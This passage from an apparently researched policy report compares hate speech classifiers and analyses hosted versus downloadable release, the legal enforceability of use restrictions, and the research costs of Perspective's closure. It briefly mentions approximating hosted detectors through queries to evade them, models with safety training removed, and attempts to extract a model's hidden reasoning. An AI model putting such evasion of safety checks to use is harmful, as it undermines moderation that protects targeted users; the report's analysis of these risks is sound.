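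| Facebook's LFTW | Download | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.549 |
| Perspective | Hosted | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | Download | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.593 |

The replication confirmed that TweetHate led on these samples and that the best hosted and downloadable detectors were close. Some of the small declines in F1 are probably not real. LFTW had the same precision and recall in both studies but a lower F1 in the second, and most of the replication's F1 scores match the formula for hateful samples alone. By that formula, TweetHate's original score would be 0.848, almost the same as the new 0.844.

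Detoxify's improvement is too large for this explanation. Part of the gain may come from the choice of threshold, since Becker and colleagues used the one that gave each detector its highest F1, while the original paper did not report its thresholds. Tuning a threshold on the test samples also tends to inflate a detector's scores.

The biggest change from the original study was on human-written posts, where most detectors scored at least 0.1 lower and both hosted services with reported results did worse than all three downloadable models in the table. For text about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Nearly all the detectors had this problem, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the thresholds they chose. Anyone who uses a hosted classifier also has to choose a threshold and could easily make a similar mistake.

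Becker and colleagues also generated a new set of samples, on which omni-moderation did best. That result is weak evidence in its favour because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, had labelled nearly all the samples. Human judgments matched the final labels for 88% of the 900 samples checked.

None of these scores predicts how well a detector would work on a social network, because about 46% of the original samples were hateful and hateful posts are much rarer there. The published figures imply that OpenAI's older model wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless samples, compared with 8% for TweetHate, though OpenAI's model also caught more of the hateful ones. If those rates held where 1% of posts were hateful, about 5% of the posts OpenAI's model flagged would be hateful, and 9% of those TweetHate flagged. Both models would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of real posts, since most don't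 mention an identity group.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation on real-world posts in which Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models, although it still performed poorly. Overall, hosted classifiers have no consistent advantage over those that are free to download, so someone whom Google or OpenAI turned away could find a reasonable substitute.

### Which risks a hosted service reduces

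Hosting gives the strongest protection to the people whose posts trained the model, because outsiders can't examine the weights and can learn about the training data only from the scores. But the posts being classified go to the provider, which shifts some of the privacy risk to the people who wrote them. If a classifier is trained on public comments and used on private messages, hosting could easily make privacy worse overall.

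Offering a classifier only as a hosted service reduces the risk of evasion only partly. The provider can watch for people testing drafts, but Shen and colleagues found that query access alone can let outsiders approximate a hosted detector. Suspicious behaviour may also be hard to recognise, because a well-meaning commenter who rewrites a post after a warning also submits several versions of it.

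Keeping the weights private does almost nothing to prevent people from generating hateful text, which they can do without a classifier. It makes large-scale surveillance somewhat harder, because the provider can set quotas and cut off users. A state with modest technical skills could avoid both limits by running a free classifier on its own computers, which would also hide its activities from Google and OpenAI.

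A hosted service can prevent some uses in untested languages. Perspective returns an error when a client requests a score for an unsupported language, whereas a downloaded English model will usually score Arabic text without warning. The provider can also correct a bias for every user. After people found in 2017 that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. Later results for text about gay people suggest this did not fully solve the problem.

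Hosting has much less effect on the decisions people make with the scores. A game company could ban every player whose messages scored above 0.7 without checking how many of those messages were harmless, and Google would receive the same requests whether or not a moderator had read each message.

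## How restrictions are enforced and where enforcement fails

To stop someone from misusing a hate speech classifier, the developer has to notice the breach, identify the user, determine which term the user broke, and impose a consequence. A hosted service makes some of these steps easier, but each form of release has at least one step where enforcement often fails.

Suppose a recruitment agency obtains a classifier whose terms forbid discriminating against people for their online behaviour. The agency runs it on job applicants' public posts and rejects everyone with a high score without telling anyone.

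### The four steps

The table shows what the developer could do about the agency under three forms of release.

| Step | Gated download | Public licence without a gate | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the breach | Only if someone talks or the agency publicises its methods | Only if someone talks or the agency publicises its methods | Possibly, if the requests look unusual, but they don't show what happens to applicants |
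| Identify the user | Check the list of people who requested access, which may contain false details | Usually no record of who has a copy | Look up the account, which may belong to an intermediary |
| Establish which term the user broke | Compare the use with the terms the agency accepted | Compare the use with the licence, if the agency's copy came with one | Often unnecessary, because the provider can close an account without proving a breach |
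| Impose a consequence | Block further downloads, complain or sue, while the agency's copy keeps working | Complain or sue, while the agency's copy keeps working | Close the account, which stops the scoring at once |

With either kind of download, the hardest part of enforcement is noticing a breach. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that a developer who has released the weights openly can enforce its terms only by monitoring for misuse and then seeking legal recourse. A university team cannot monitor recruitment agencies, so it would have to rely on a report from a former employee, a journalist, or an applicant who somehow learned why they were rejected.

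Enforcement requires all four steps, so their chances multiply. Suppose the developer notices 5% of breaches, identifies the user in 60% of those, can show which term the user broke in 70% of the remaining cases, and manages to impose a consequence in half of what is left. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the chances shrink:

0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.01

Only about 1% of breaches would have a consequence. Perfectly clear terms would raise the figure to 1.5%, and a guaranteed penalty would raise it to 2.1%. Noticing half of all breaches would raise it to 10.5%. A developer with limited time might therefore do better by giving people an easy, confidential way to report misuse than by rewriting its list of forbidden uses.

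### Consequences without a lawsuit

A provider can close an account quickly and without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. A political action committee had built the chatbot with OpenAI's model to talk to voters. OpenAI has also threatened to ban people who try to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. The chatbot was public, and attempts to extract hidden reasoning are visible in the requests. The recruitment agency's breach would be neither public nor visible in its requests, because an applicant's posts look much like any others.

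Hosted providers don't necessarily check for everything they forbid. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice, although the developers' policies restricted such use. They also point out that closer monitoring would mean reading potentially confidential material.

Blocking further downloads doesn't affect the agency's copy, so a developer who has released the weights might complain to someone with authority over the user instead. This can work well against academics, who usually have the most to lose professionally. A university can investigate, and the ethics board that approved a study can suspend it if the researcher departs from the approved plan. A complaint to the recruitment agency would go to the people who set up the screening, and one to a ministry might reach the officials who ordered it. Complaints are therefore least effective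 against the organisations that could do the most harm. Publicity might worry the agency more than a complaint would, because its clients could leave.

If someone republishes the weights, the developer can ask the model host to remove them. Meta tried this in 2023 with its first LLaMA language model, which leaked soon after Meta offered it to approved researchers only. It sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that gives hosts a procedure for removing infringing material. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. If a company as large as Meta couldn't contain a leaked model, a university lab probably couldn't either, although far fewer people would be determined to copy a little-known classifier.

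### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights in most cases. Where it doesn't, developers lack what would be their strongest legal claim, because copyright binds everyone, including people who never accepted any terms.

They argue, first, that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office's guidance on AI-generated material requires a person to have had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. People who train a classifier choose the examples and the method, but an algorithm sets the weights. The people who labelled YouTube comments for IMSyPP's classifier, for instance, didn't choose any of the numbers in its weights file. Second, US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning a text into a score.

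The best analogy in favor of copyright protection for model weights is compiled software. Courts protect a program's ones and zeros, even though hardly anyone can read them. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no person wrote an earlier version of the weights.

A developer could also claim copyright in its choice and arrangement of training examples. This argument is weak for a chatbot trained on whatever its developer could collect from the web, but somewhat stronger for a hate speech classifier whose team selected each comment and wrote rules for labelling it. However, the copyright would cover the dataset. To extend it to the weights, the developer would have to show that they are substantially similar to the dataset, and a file of numbers bears little resemblance to a collection of YouTube comments. The software that runs a classifier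 is more likely to qualify for copyright, but the agency could run the same weights with different software.

Even if a court accepted that copyright covered the weights, it might not treat a use restriction as part of the copyright licence. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises enforceable only under contract law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that terms in an open-source software licence were enforceable copyright conditions. A requirement to keep the licence notice with every copy clearly concerns copying, but a ban on using scores to reject job applicants is harder to connect to it. Licences such as BigCode's call their restrictions conditions, but a court could still treat them as covenants.

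The law may develop differently elsewhere. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video platform Douyin against Yiruike, a company that had used Douyin's image-transformation model in its B612 app. Wininger's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the court protected the model under unfair competition law, but not copyright law, because Yiruike had directly used its architecture and parameters without permission, which disrupted competition and harmed consumers. A company that sells a classifier might use similar reasoning against a rival that copied it. It would help a university much less, because a recruitment agency that misuses a free classifier isn't competing with the university.

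Two European rulings address the separate question of whether weights contain copies of the works a model learned from. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) summarises them. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy without proof that it had stored any of Getty's pictures, and that case is now on appeal. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics. Neither ruling establishes that the developer owns the weights. If a classifier had memorised people's posts, the Munich reasoning would be more useful to the people who wrote them.

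### Whether a click forms a contract

A contract claim can succeed without copyright, but the developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, distinguished three common ways of presenting terms online. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap", in which the user actively accepts the terms. They don't enforce "browsewrap", which states somewhere on a site that visitors are bound. A "sign-in wrap", which puts a notice next to a sign-up button, falls in between.

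The tick boxes for AI2's WildGuard are clearly clickwrap. Koala AI states that anyone who uses its HateSpeechDetector accepts the licence, which is much closer to browsewrap. A developer who wants an enforceable promise should therefore add a gate, even one that approves everybody, because a click is much better evidence of agreement than a sentence on a model card.

Clicking to accept a classifier's terms binds only the person or organisation that clicked. A recruitment agency that got its copy from a file-sharing site may never have agreed to them. Google says its Gemma terms apply wherever a copy came from, but a contract can't normally bind someone who never agreed to it. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a data collection company, had broken Meta's terms by gathering public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging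 in.

Even a valid agreement may be unenforceable because of a US doctrine called preemption. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use its terms to recreate rights that Congress chose not to grant.

Courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court saw this as a claim about control over copying. In 2024 Judge William Alsup ruled in a dispute between X and Bright Data that X could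 not use its terms to set up a "private copyright system" over posts it didn't own.

Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to AI companies' terms. The table adapts their analysis to a classifier.

| Restriction | Argument against enforcing it | Argument for enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| No training of models that imitate the classifier | It closely resembles copyright's control over copies and derivative works | Courts that follow *ProCD* enforce most valid contracts |
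| Non-commercial use only | It limits who may use material that nobody owns | *ProCD* upheld a similar ban, which works much like a demand for payment |
| No surveillance or discrimination | It could still give the developer private control over unprotected weights | It concerns harm to people, and Judge Alsup accepted that privacy laws fall outside copyright |

Courts are therefore more likely to enforce terms against surveillance or discrimination than terms that protect a company from competitors. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should enforce terms of the first kind unless they disguise commercial restrictions. This is encouraging for developers concerned mainly with misuse, though some of these terms could still be at risk if other courts adopt Alsup's approach.

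### Who can sue, and for what loss

The rejected applicants have suffered most, but they didn't sign the agreement and may not know it exists. The developer can sue the agency if the agency accepted the developer's terms, but may not be able to if the agency bought a fine-tuned version from a vendor.

The developer would then have to prove a loss. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues for what it lost, and a university that gives its classifier away hasn't lost a sale. It might say that the agency damaged its reputation, but it would need evidence that anyone had connected the university with the agency. In the X case, the court found that X couldn't show an injury from the collection of public posts because it didn't own them. Henderson and Lemley expect AI companies to have similar trouble when they claim no ownership of a model's output. A court order to stop would be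 more useful to the university than money, but a US court usually expects proof of harm that money couldn't repair before it issues one.

A researcher agreement could specify in advance the sum owed for a breach. Courts tend to reject sums that look like a punishment, so the amount would need some connection to a real expense, such as investigating the breach and notifying people whose posts had leaked.

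Large companies have a further reason to avoid court. Many trained their models on material collected from websites whose terms may have forbidden the collection. If one of these companies persuaded a judge to enforce a use restriction strictly, website owners could cite the ruling against it. Classifier developers who try to enforce their terms could face the same problem, because many of them trained on social media posts and may have to explain how they complied with the terms of platforms such as Twitter.

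Public authorities can often act where a developer can't. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The suit was brought under California's law against unfair business practices, so the city didn't need to own the models. Similarly, a rejected job applicant could complain to a regulator that enforces employment or privacy law, regardless of what the classifier's licence allowed.

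For this reason Henderson and Lemley want legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, so that the rules don't depend on each company's terms. They criticise California's AI Transparency Act for relying on licences. Under the Act, developers of certain generative systems must require licensees by contract to keep a feature for labelling AI-generated content. Developers must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the feature. The Act doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, which generate no content to label. It also depends on revocation having some legal effect, which is uncertain if nobody owns the weights.

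Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Penalties might discourage a large company from claiming rights it doesn't have, but they could also frighten a small lab into dropping a sensible ban on surveillance because no court had tested it.

### What model hosts have done

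A model host can remove a file without proving that anyone owns it. The best-known early case involved GPT-4chan, a text generator rather than a classifier. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, published the model in June 2022 after fine-tuning it on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He had also let bots post its output on the board. Hugging Face first turned off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser and later disabled downloads, both without a copyright claim or a lawsuit.

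GPT-4chan was easy to judge because its main output was hateful text. A hate speech classifier is much harder for a host to judge, because the host can't tell from the file who will use it or why.

Intellectual property complaints follow a more formal route. Hugging Face's public log, *takedown-notices*, has entries from 2022 labelled with the names of the AI companies Silero, Stability AI and NovelAI. Another entry concerns a synthetic voice of Xi Jinping. A note attributes the entry to the developer of so-vits-svc, a voice conversion program, so the complaint apparently came from a software developer and not from Xi. The 2024 entries include the Pokémon Company, the New York Times and Stability AI again. This procedure can help a developer who finds an unauthorised copy of its classifier, but not a job applicant whom the classifier wrongly flagged.

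ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms, holds a version of Hugging Face's content policy dated April 10, 2025, which was still on the site in August 2026. The policy lets Hugging Face remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts. Someone who receives a takedown notice can contest it, and the person who complained then has 14 US business days to take legal action, so a developer who sent the notice must decide quickly whether to test its copyright in court. If the developer doesn't sue, US law generally lets the host restore the material.

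The policy restricts material "promoting discrimination or hate speech", according to ConductAtlas. The word "promoting" should protect hate speech datasets that researchers publish to train classifiers, though a moderator would have to look at the context. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other types of content as machine learning develops, and that its terms of service allow removal at its sole discretion. Hugging Face therefore has ample power over what people upload, but little over the recruitment agency, because the agency uploaded nothing.

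The reporting procedure may also discourage people who know about misuse from reporting it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion on the site, whereas reports about a comment go to the moderation team. An employee of the recruitment agency who reported its screening through a public discussion would risk being identified.

Recent investigations suggest that Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly, even when the harm is far more obvious than that of a misused classifier. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site, and seven would undress a photographed woman in response to a plain request. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample. The US Congress's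 Joint Economic Committee (2026) then wrote to Hugging Face about the findings. These tools ran in a web browser through the site's own "Spaces" feature, so the company had far more control over them than over a file on someone's computer.

In November 2026 Hugging Face removed a model that its developer had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that many similar models remained. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safety training. Some of these models may be harmless, but the labels make them easy to find. Moderators would have no such label to help them find people who use an ordinary hate speech classifier to screen job applicants.

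### How terms and gates disappear

Every approved user of a gated classifier can upload a copy somewhere else, and people who download that copy won't see the form. Suppose a developer approves 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of republishing the weights. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

Linkspreed's gated classifier had 31 monthly downloads. With that many users, the chance of a leak is about 14%. These odds are also invented, but they suggest that access restrictions last longer when few people want the model. This helps restricted hate speech classifiers, because free substitutes give people little reason to leak them.

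Demand can also rise suddenly when people expect to lose a model. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Its users organised on Discord to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they downloaded them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. These models were banned rather than gated, but anyone with a copy of a gated model could also re-upload it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that several prolific uploaders still had their accounts when it was published. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, including content reported by users.

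A host could automatically catch exact copies, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. Even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so someone would then have to recognise the model from its behaviour or description.

Licence terms can also disappear while the model remains publicly available. Henderson and Lemley write that researchers regularly republish models or derivatives under different licences, and that other copies carry altered terms or none, but they don't estimate how often this happens. The Gemma derivatives that switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT are one example. Some of these changes are probably careless, since a person who fine-tunes a model may pick a familiar licence from a menu.

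Suppose a student fine-tunes a classifier under OpenRAIL-M and labels the result MIT, and a recruitment agency downloads it and uses it to reject applicants. The student broke the original licence, but the agency could reasonably say that it relied on the label. If a court agreed that copyright covered the weights, the original developer might still have a claim against the agency, because the student couldn't give away someone else's rights. Without copyright, the developer could probably bring only a contract claim against the student, who may have no money and wasn't the one who used the classifier to reject applicants.

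### Why so few cases are known

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear. For example, Stable Diffusion's terms prohibit harassment and exploitation, but many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. No private lawsuit against these users had followed. None of the enforcement actions described above was against a user of a hate speech classifier.

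This would be weak evidence that users comply. Under the invented figures for the four steps, if 100 organisations broke a classifier's terms, there would be a 35% chance that none of them faced any consequence. The developer would never learn of most of the breaches. Any consequences could also be private, since a provider that closes an account or a university that disciplines a researcher rarely announces it.

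Developers publish little evidence about enforcement. In a 2024 survey of acceptable-use policies for general-purpose models, Kevin Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. The other seven may have enforced theirs without saying so, and a description of a procedure doesn't show how often a company uses it. Annual counts of reports received, accounts closed and appeals upheld would be more informative. A provider that hosts its classifier could compile these from its own records, but a developer of a downloadable classifier could count only the complaints it received.

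## What restrictions cost research and when they are worth it

Weak enforcement limits how much misuse a restriction can prevent, but the restriction still burdens honest researchers, who fill in the forms and keep to the terms. The best-documented harm is to research that depended on Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google only ever offered as a hosted service.

### Research that depended on Perspective

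Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it as a baseline for comparison with other systems. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discourse and 29 to filter training text for language models. The other 18 were critiques. The true total is probably higher, since the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to read.

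Changes to the model affect the baseline papers least. If Perspective missed a certain kind of hate in 2021, that is still true of the 2021 model. But the 140 papers that evaluated models, studied discourse or filtered text used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so errors in its scores could become errors in their conclusions.

Some of the problems that Hartmann and colleagues describe could have occurred even if anyone could download the classifier. Many researchers mistakenly treated toxicity scores as a measure of hate speech. Some developers also made the mistake of using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished models. If Perspective wrongly flags African American English, the filter removes it from the training data, and evaluating the model with Perspective won't reveal the loss.

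Keeping code secret did hide some faults, however. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Anyone with access to the code could have seen it.

### Why unannounced retraining breaks replication

Google had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since slurs change and early versions had known biases. But it did not publish version numbers for the new models, and Jigsaw announced only some of the changes.

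Suppose a model gave a sentence a toxicity score of 0.55 one year and 0.42 the next. With a threshold of 0.5, a team using the model in the first year would count the sentence as toxic, and a team repeating the study a year later would count it as harmless. Because the second team could not run the old model, it could not tell whether the first team had made a mistake or the model had changed.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Its developers had scored the prompts with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell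 from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%.

The team also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that had kept each model's original score as it added new models. On the main measure, the share of outputs that Perspective labels toxic, only 13 scores changed, but 24 models changed position. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its score stayed at 9.6%. The least toxic models barely moved, so someone who only wanted to pick a safe model would probably have made the same choice.

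Comparisons between papers can also go wrong, because researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier publications. The paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, used scores copied this way. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text a few months after the paper's acceptance, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less favorably with the older techniques than it had in the original paper.

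### What will survive the closure

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective on December 31 because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate tool for this task. It offers no direct help with migration. Once the service closes, nobody outside Google will be able to check a Perspective score by running the model.

Hartmann and colleagues preserved part of the record by sending 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million texts. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Their archive contains the scores, the time of each request and an identifier for each text, but users have to get the texts themselves from the original datasets.

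A developer can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same posts. It can't supply scores for new posts, and because its scores come from the model as it was in mid-2026, they won't reproduce a result from 2020.

The team therefore asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the guidelines it gave annotators and its remaining data on how scores were distributed. Jigsaw does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026. It has been fairly open in other ways. For example, its *Research* page describes a public competition based on about 2 million comments. Researchers can train a similar classifier on such data, but they can't recover the old scores from it.

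### What outsiders can test without the weights

Much useful testing requires only scores. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) annotated 240,000 tweets from one day in 2022, drawn at random from eight languages and four countries, and used them to test Perspective and popular downloadable classifiers.

Their measure, average precision, reflects how well a classifier puts hateful tweets at the top of a ranked list. To calculate it, go down the list and, at each hateful tweet, note what share of the tweets so far are hateful. Then average those shares. If a list has three hateful tweets, in positions 1, 4 and 10, the average precision is:

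(1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6, or 60%

Across all models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's short test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop reflects how rare hate is on Twitter, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful, which is about 0.7% for these tweets and more than half for HateCheck. Even so, published test results can be badly misleading. The best downloadable Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic data but 3.5% on tweets.

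The table gives average precision on the random tweets for some of the languages and countries.

| Tweets | Best downloadable hate speech classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| French | 16.0% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| German | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| English | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Arabic | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| India | 7.8% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | None found | 9.1% |

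Perspective was well ahead in several rows, even though Google designed it to detect toxicity rather than hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues again used it as the best purpose-built classifier in their larger 2026 study. Perspective, which closes this month, is therefore one of the better tools for ranking real posts.

Outsiders can find a bias through a hosted service without being able to explain it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Anyone with an account could have discovered this with two requests. The next table shows what a researcher would need to investigate further.

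| Question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the classifier flag harmless posts in a dialect? | Scores for posts that people have labelled |
| Has the model changed since last year? | Scores for the same sentences on both dates |
| Can anyone reproduce a score from 2020? | The 2020 weights, or a hosted copy of that version |
| Which parts of the model produce a wrong flag? | The weights, though changing one word at a time gives a rough answer |
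| Could an attacker recover the training posts? | The weights for the most thorough test, and the training posts to check the results |
| Would further training fix a bias? | The weights |
| Did the annotators or the choice of posts cause a bias? | The training data and records of the annotation |

The Hindi score might be due to too few Hindi examples or to annotators who didn't recognise the word, and the weights alone would not show which. A developer that wants outsiders to investigate bias should therefore publish its annotation records, even if it keeps the model private.

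Hartmann and colleagues also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published model cards, training data and some of its own bias tests, which made its failures easier to document. A provider that publishes nothing may attract less criticism because outsiders have less to examine.

### Who approval rules shut out

Approval rules tend to favour people at universities. ISAAC's agreement, for example, limits the corpus to non-commercial academic research. A first-year doctoral student is therefore more likely to get access than a charity that records attacks on refugees, even though the charity may know far more about hate speech.

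The EU has made a similar distinction in law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying risks to society. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers at non-profit bodies can get data that is already public on a platform, but only people affiliated with a research institution can apply for non-public data. Some civil society institutes would qualify as research institutions because research is their main purpose, but a campaign group with two analysts probably would not.

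Even well-placed academics can be refused data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. Their team came from two Dutch universities, and two of its three members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied on the day the EU's portal opened in October 2025. Ireland's regulator, which handles TikTok because the company has its EU base there, rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. One reason was that the team had not proved that its members were researchers, because it sent documents in a language the Irish authority doesn't officially use.

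Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this, and they applied before regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants may do better. Their main advice is to involve the university's data protection officer, security staff and lawyers from the start, though a small university may not have all of these people.

Institutions in poorer countries face a further limit under Article 40. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that researchers anywhere can in principle apply for data, but only to study risks in the EU. A team in Nairobi could request data on hate speech in Germany but not in Kenya, the one country for which HateDay found no dedicated downloadable classifier.

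Access can remain unequal even when models are free to download, because the largest guard models need expensive hardware, though a small BERT classifier runs on an ordinary computer. Perspective cost nothing and required only an internet connection, so its closure may harm researchers with little computing power most. But a downloadable classifier did more than three times as well as Perspective on Nigerian tweets. Researchers who know a country's languages and politics can sometimes build a much better classifier than a global service offers, if they can get a model to start from.

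### The case for restricting access

A developer can lift restrictions on a classifier later but can't recall it after release. Suppose a lab trains a classifier on private messages that users have reported, and needs three months to test whether an attacker could recover any of them. Waiting delays other researchers by three months, but if the lab releases the model first and then discovers a leak, the messages may be exposed permanently. That risk is a good reason to wait for a specific test. It is a poor reason to withhold a model indefinitely when the developer has no plans to investigate further.

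The people who would suffer from a release are often not the people who benefit from it. A researcher gains a publication, while a member of a targeted minority may receive abuse adjusted to get past the filter, or lose an account because a reclaimed slur was misclassified as an attack. Developers should give these people's interests a lot of weight. But those interests don't always favour restriction, because the same people suffer when outsiders can't examine a biased classifier. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define what any successor to Perspective measures. Developers could also ask representatives of these communities to help review access requests.

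Requiring approval can make careless users think about what they are doing. A form might include questions about which language the user will apply the classifier to, what will happen to flagged posts, and who will review them. Someone who can't say who will review the posts may realise that they aren't ready to use the classifier. Well-meaning misuse is the best-documented kind, so even a small improvement would matter. However, there seems to be no study of whether such forms change what people do, and a form that approves everyone immediately might work as well as one that makes them wait.

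Despite their rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict vetting for sensitive platform data. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if researchers could get such data without strong safeguards. Their argument applies well to a collection of users' posts but much less well to an ordinary classifier's weights.

A restriction helps only to the extent that it changes what happens. Roughly, it is worth imposing when:

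(chance of harm if released − chance of harm if restricted) × size of the harm > value of the research lost

Suppose a ministry has a 10% chance of misusing a classifier if it is freely available, and a 9% chance of doing the same harm with another model if it isn't. Restricting the classifier then lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The value of the lost research should include the biases that outsiders would have found, as well as the papers they would have published.

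### Whether open substitutes leave anything to protect

For an ordinary English classifier, the difference in risk is probably close to zero. In HateBench, a free model did about as well as the best hosted services, and people can also download capable guard models. The non-profit ROOST now offers a classifier from the gaming company Roblox that detects policy violations in speech in 30 languages. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* goes further and argues that closed systems "concentrate risk". That view is expected from an organisation that exists to promote open tools, but it is easy to confirm that substitutes are available.

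Substitutes vary in quality, however. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Discourse, which makes forum software, found that Detoxify worked well for companies with no tolerance for rudeness but flagged too much in more relaxed communities, and planned to drop it. HateDay's French and Spanish results suggest that switching from Perspective to a downloadable classifier could also greatly reduce accuracy, at least with those available in 2024.

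If good substitutes exist, restricting a classifier prevents little misuse, but it also hinders researchers less, because they can use the substitutes too. When nothing comparable is available, the restriction matters much more for both misuse and research.

Suppose a university builds the first good hate speech classifier for a language spoken mainly by a persecuted minority. The government could set a low threshold and use it to find angry posts in a language that few officials can read. A human rights group could use the same model to document calls for violence. A free release would help both, while keeping the model private would also deny it to the human rights group. With only a handful of likely applicants, the university could investigate each one, approve the human rights group and refuse the government. This is probably the best case for an approval process, but the process would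 fail if its rules admitted only academics, since that would exclude the human rights group. The case may also weaken as general language models improve in less common languages.

The availability of other classifiers is irrelevant when the risk comes from the training data. If a classifier has memorised messages to a suicide helpline, releasing it could expose the people who wrote them, even if many similar classifiers are already public. The developer should test for leaks, remove identifying details before training, or keep the weights private.

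A platform has some reason to withhold the exact model it uses for moderation, since people trying to evade moderation would learn more from it than from a public substitute. Withholding the model helps less if human moderators make the final decision or if the platform retrains it often.

### Arrangements between free release and refusal

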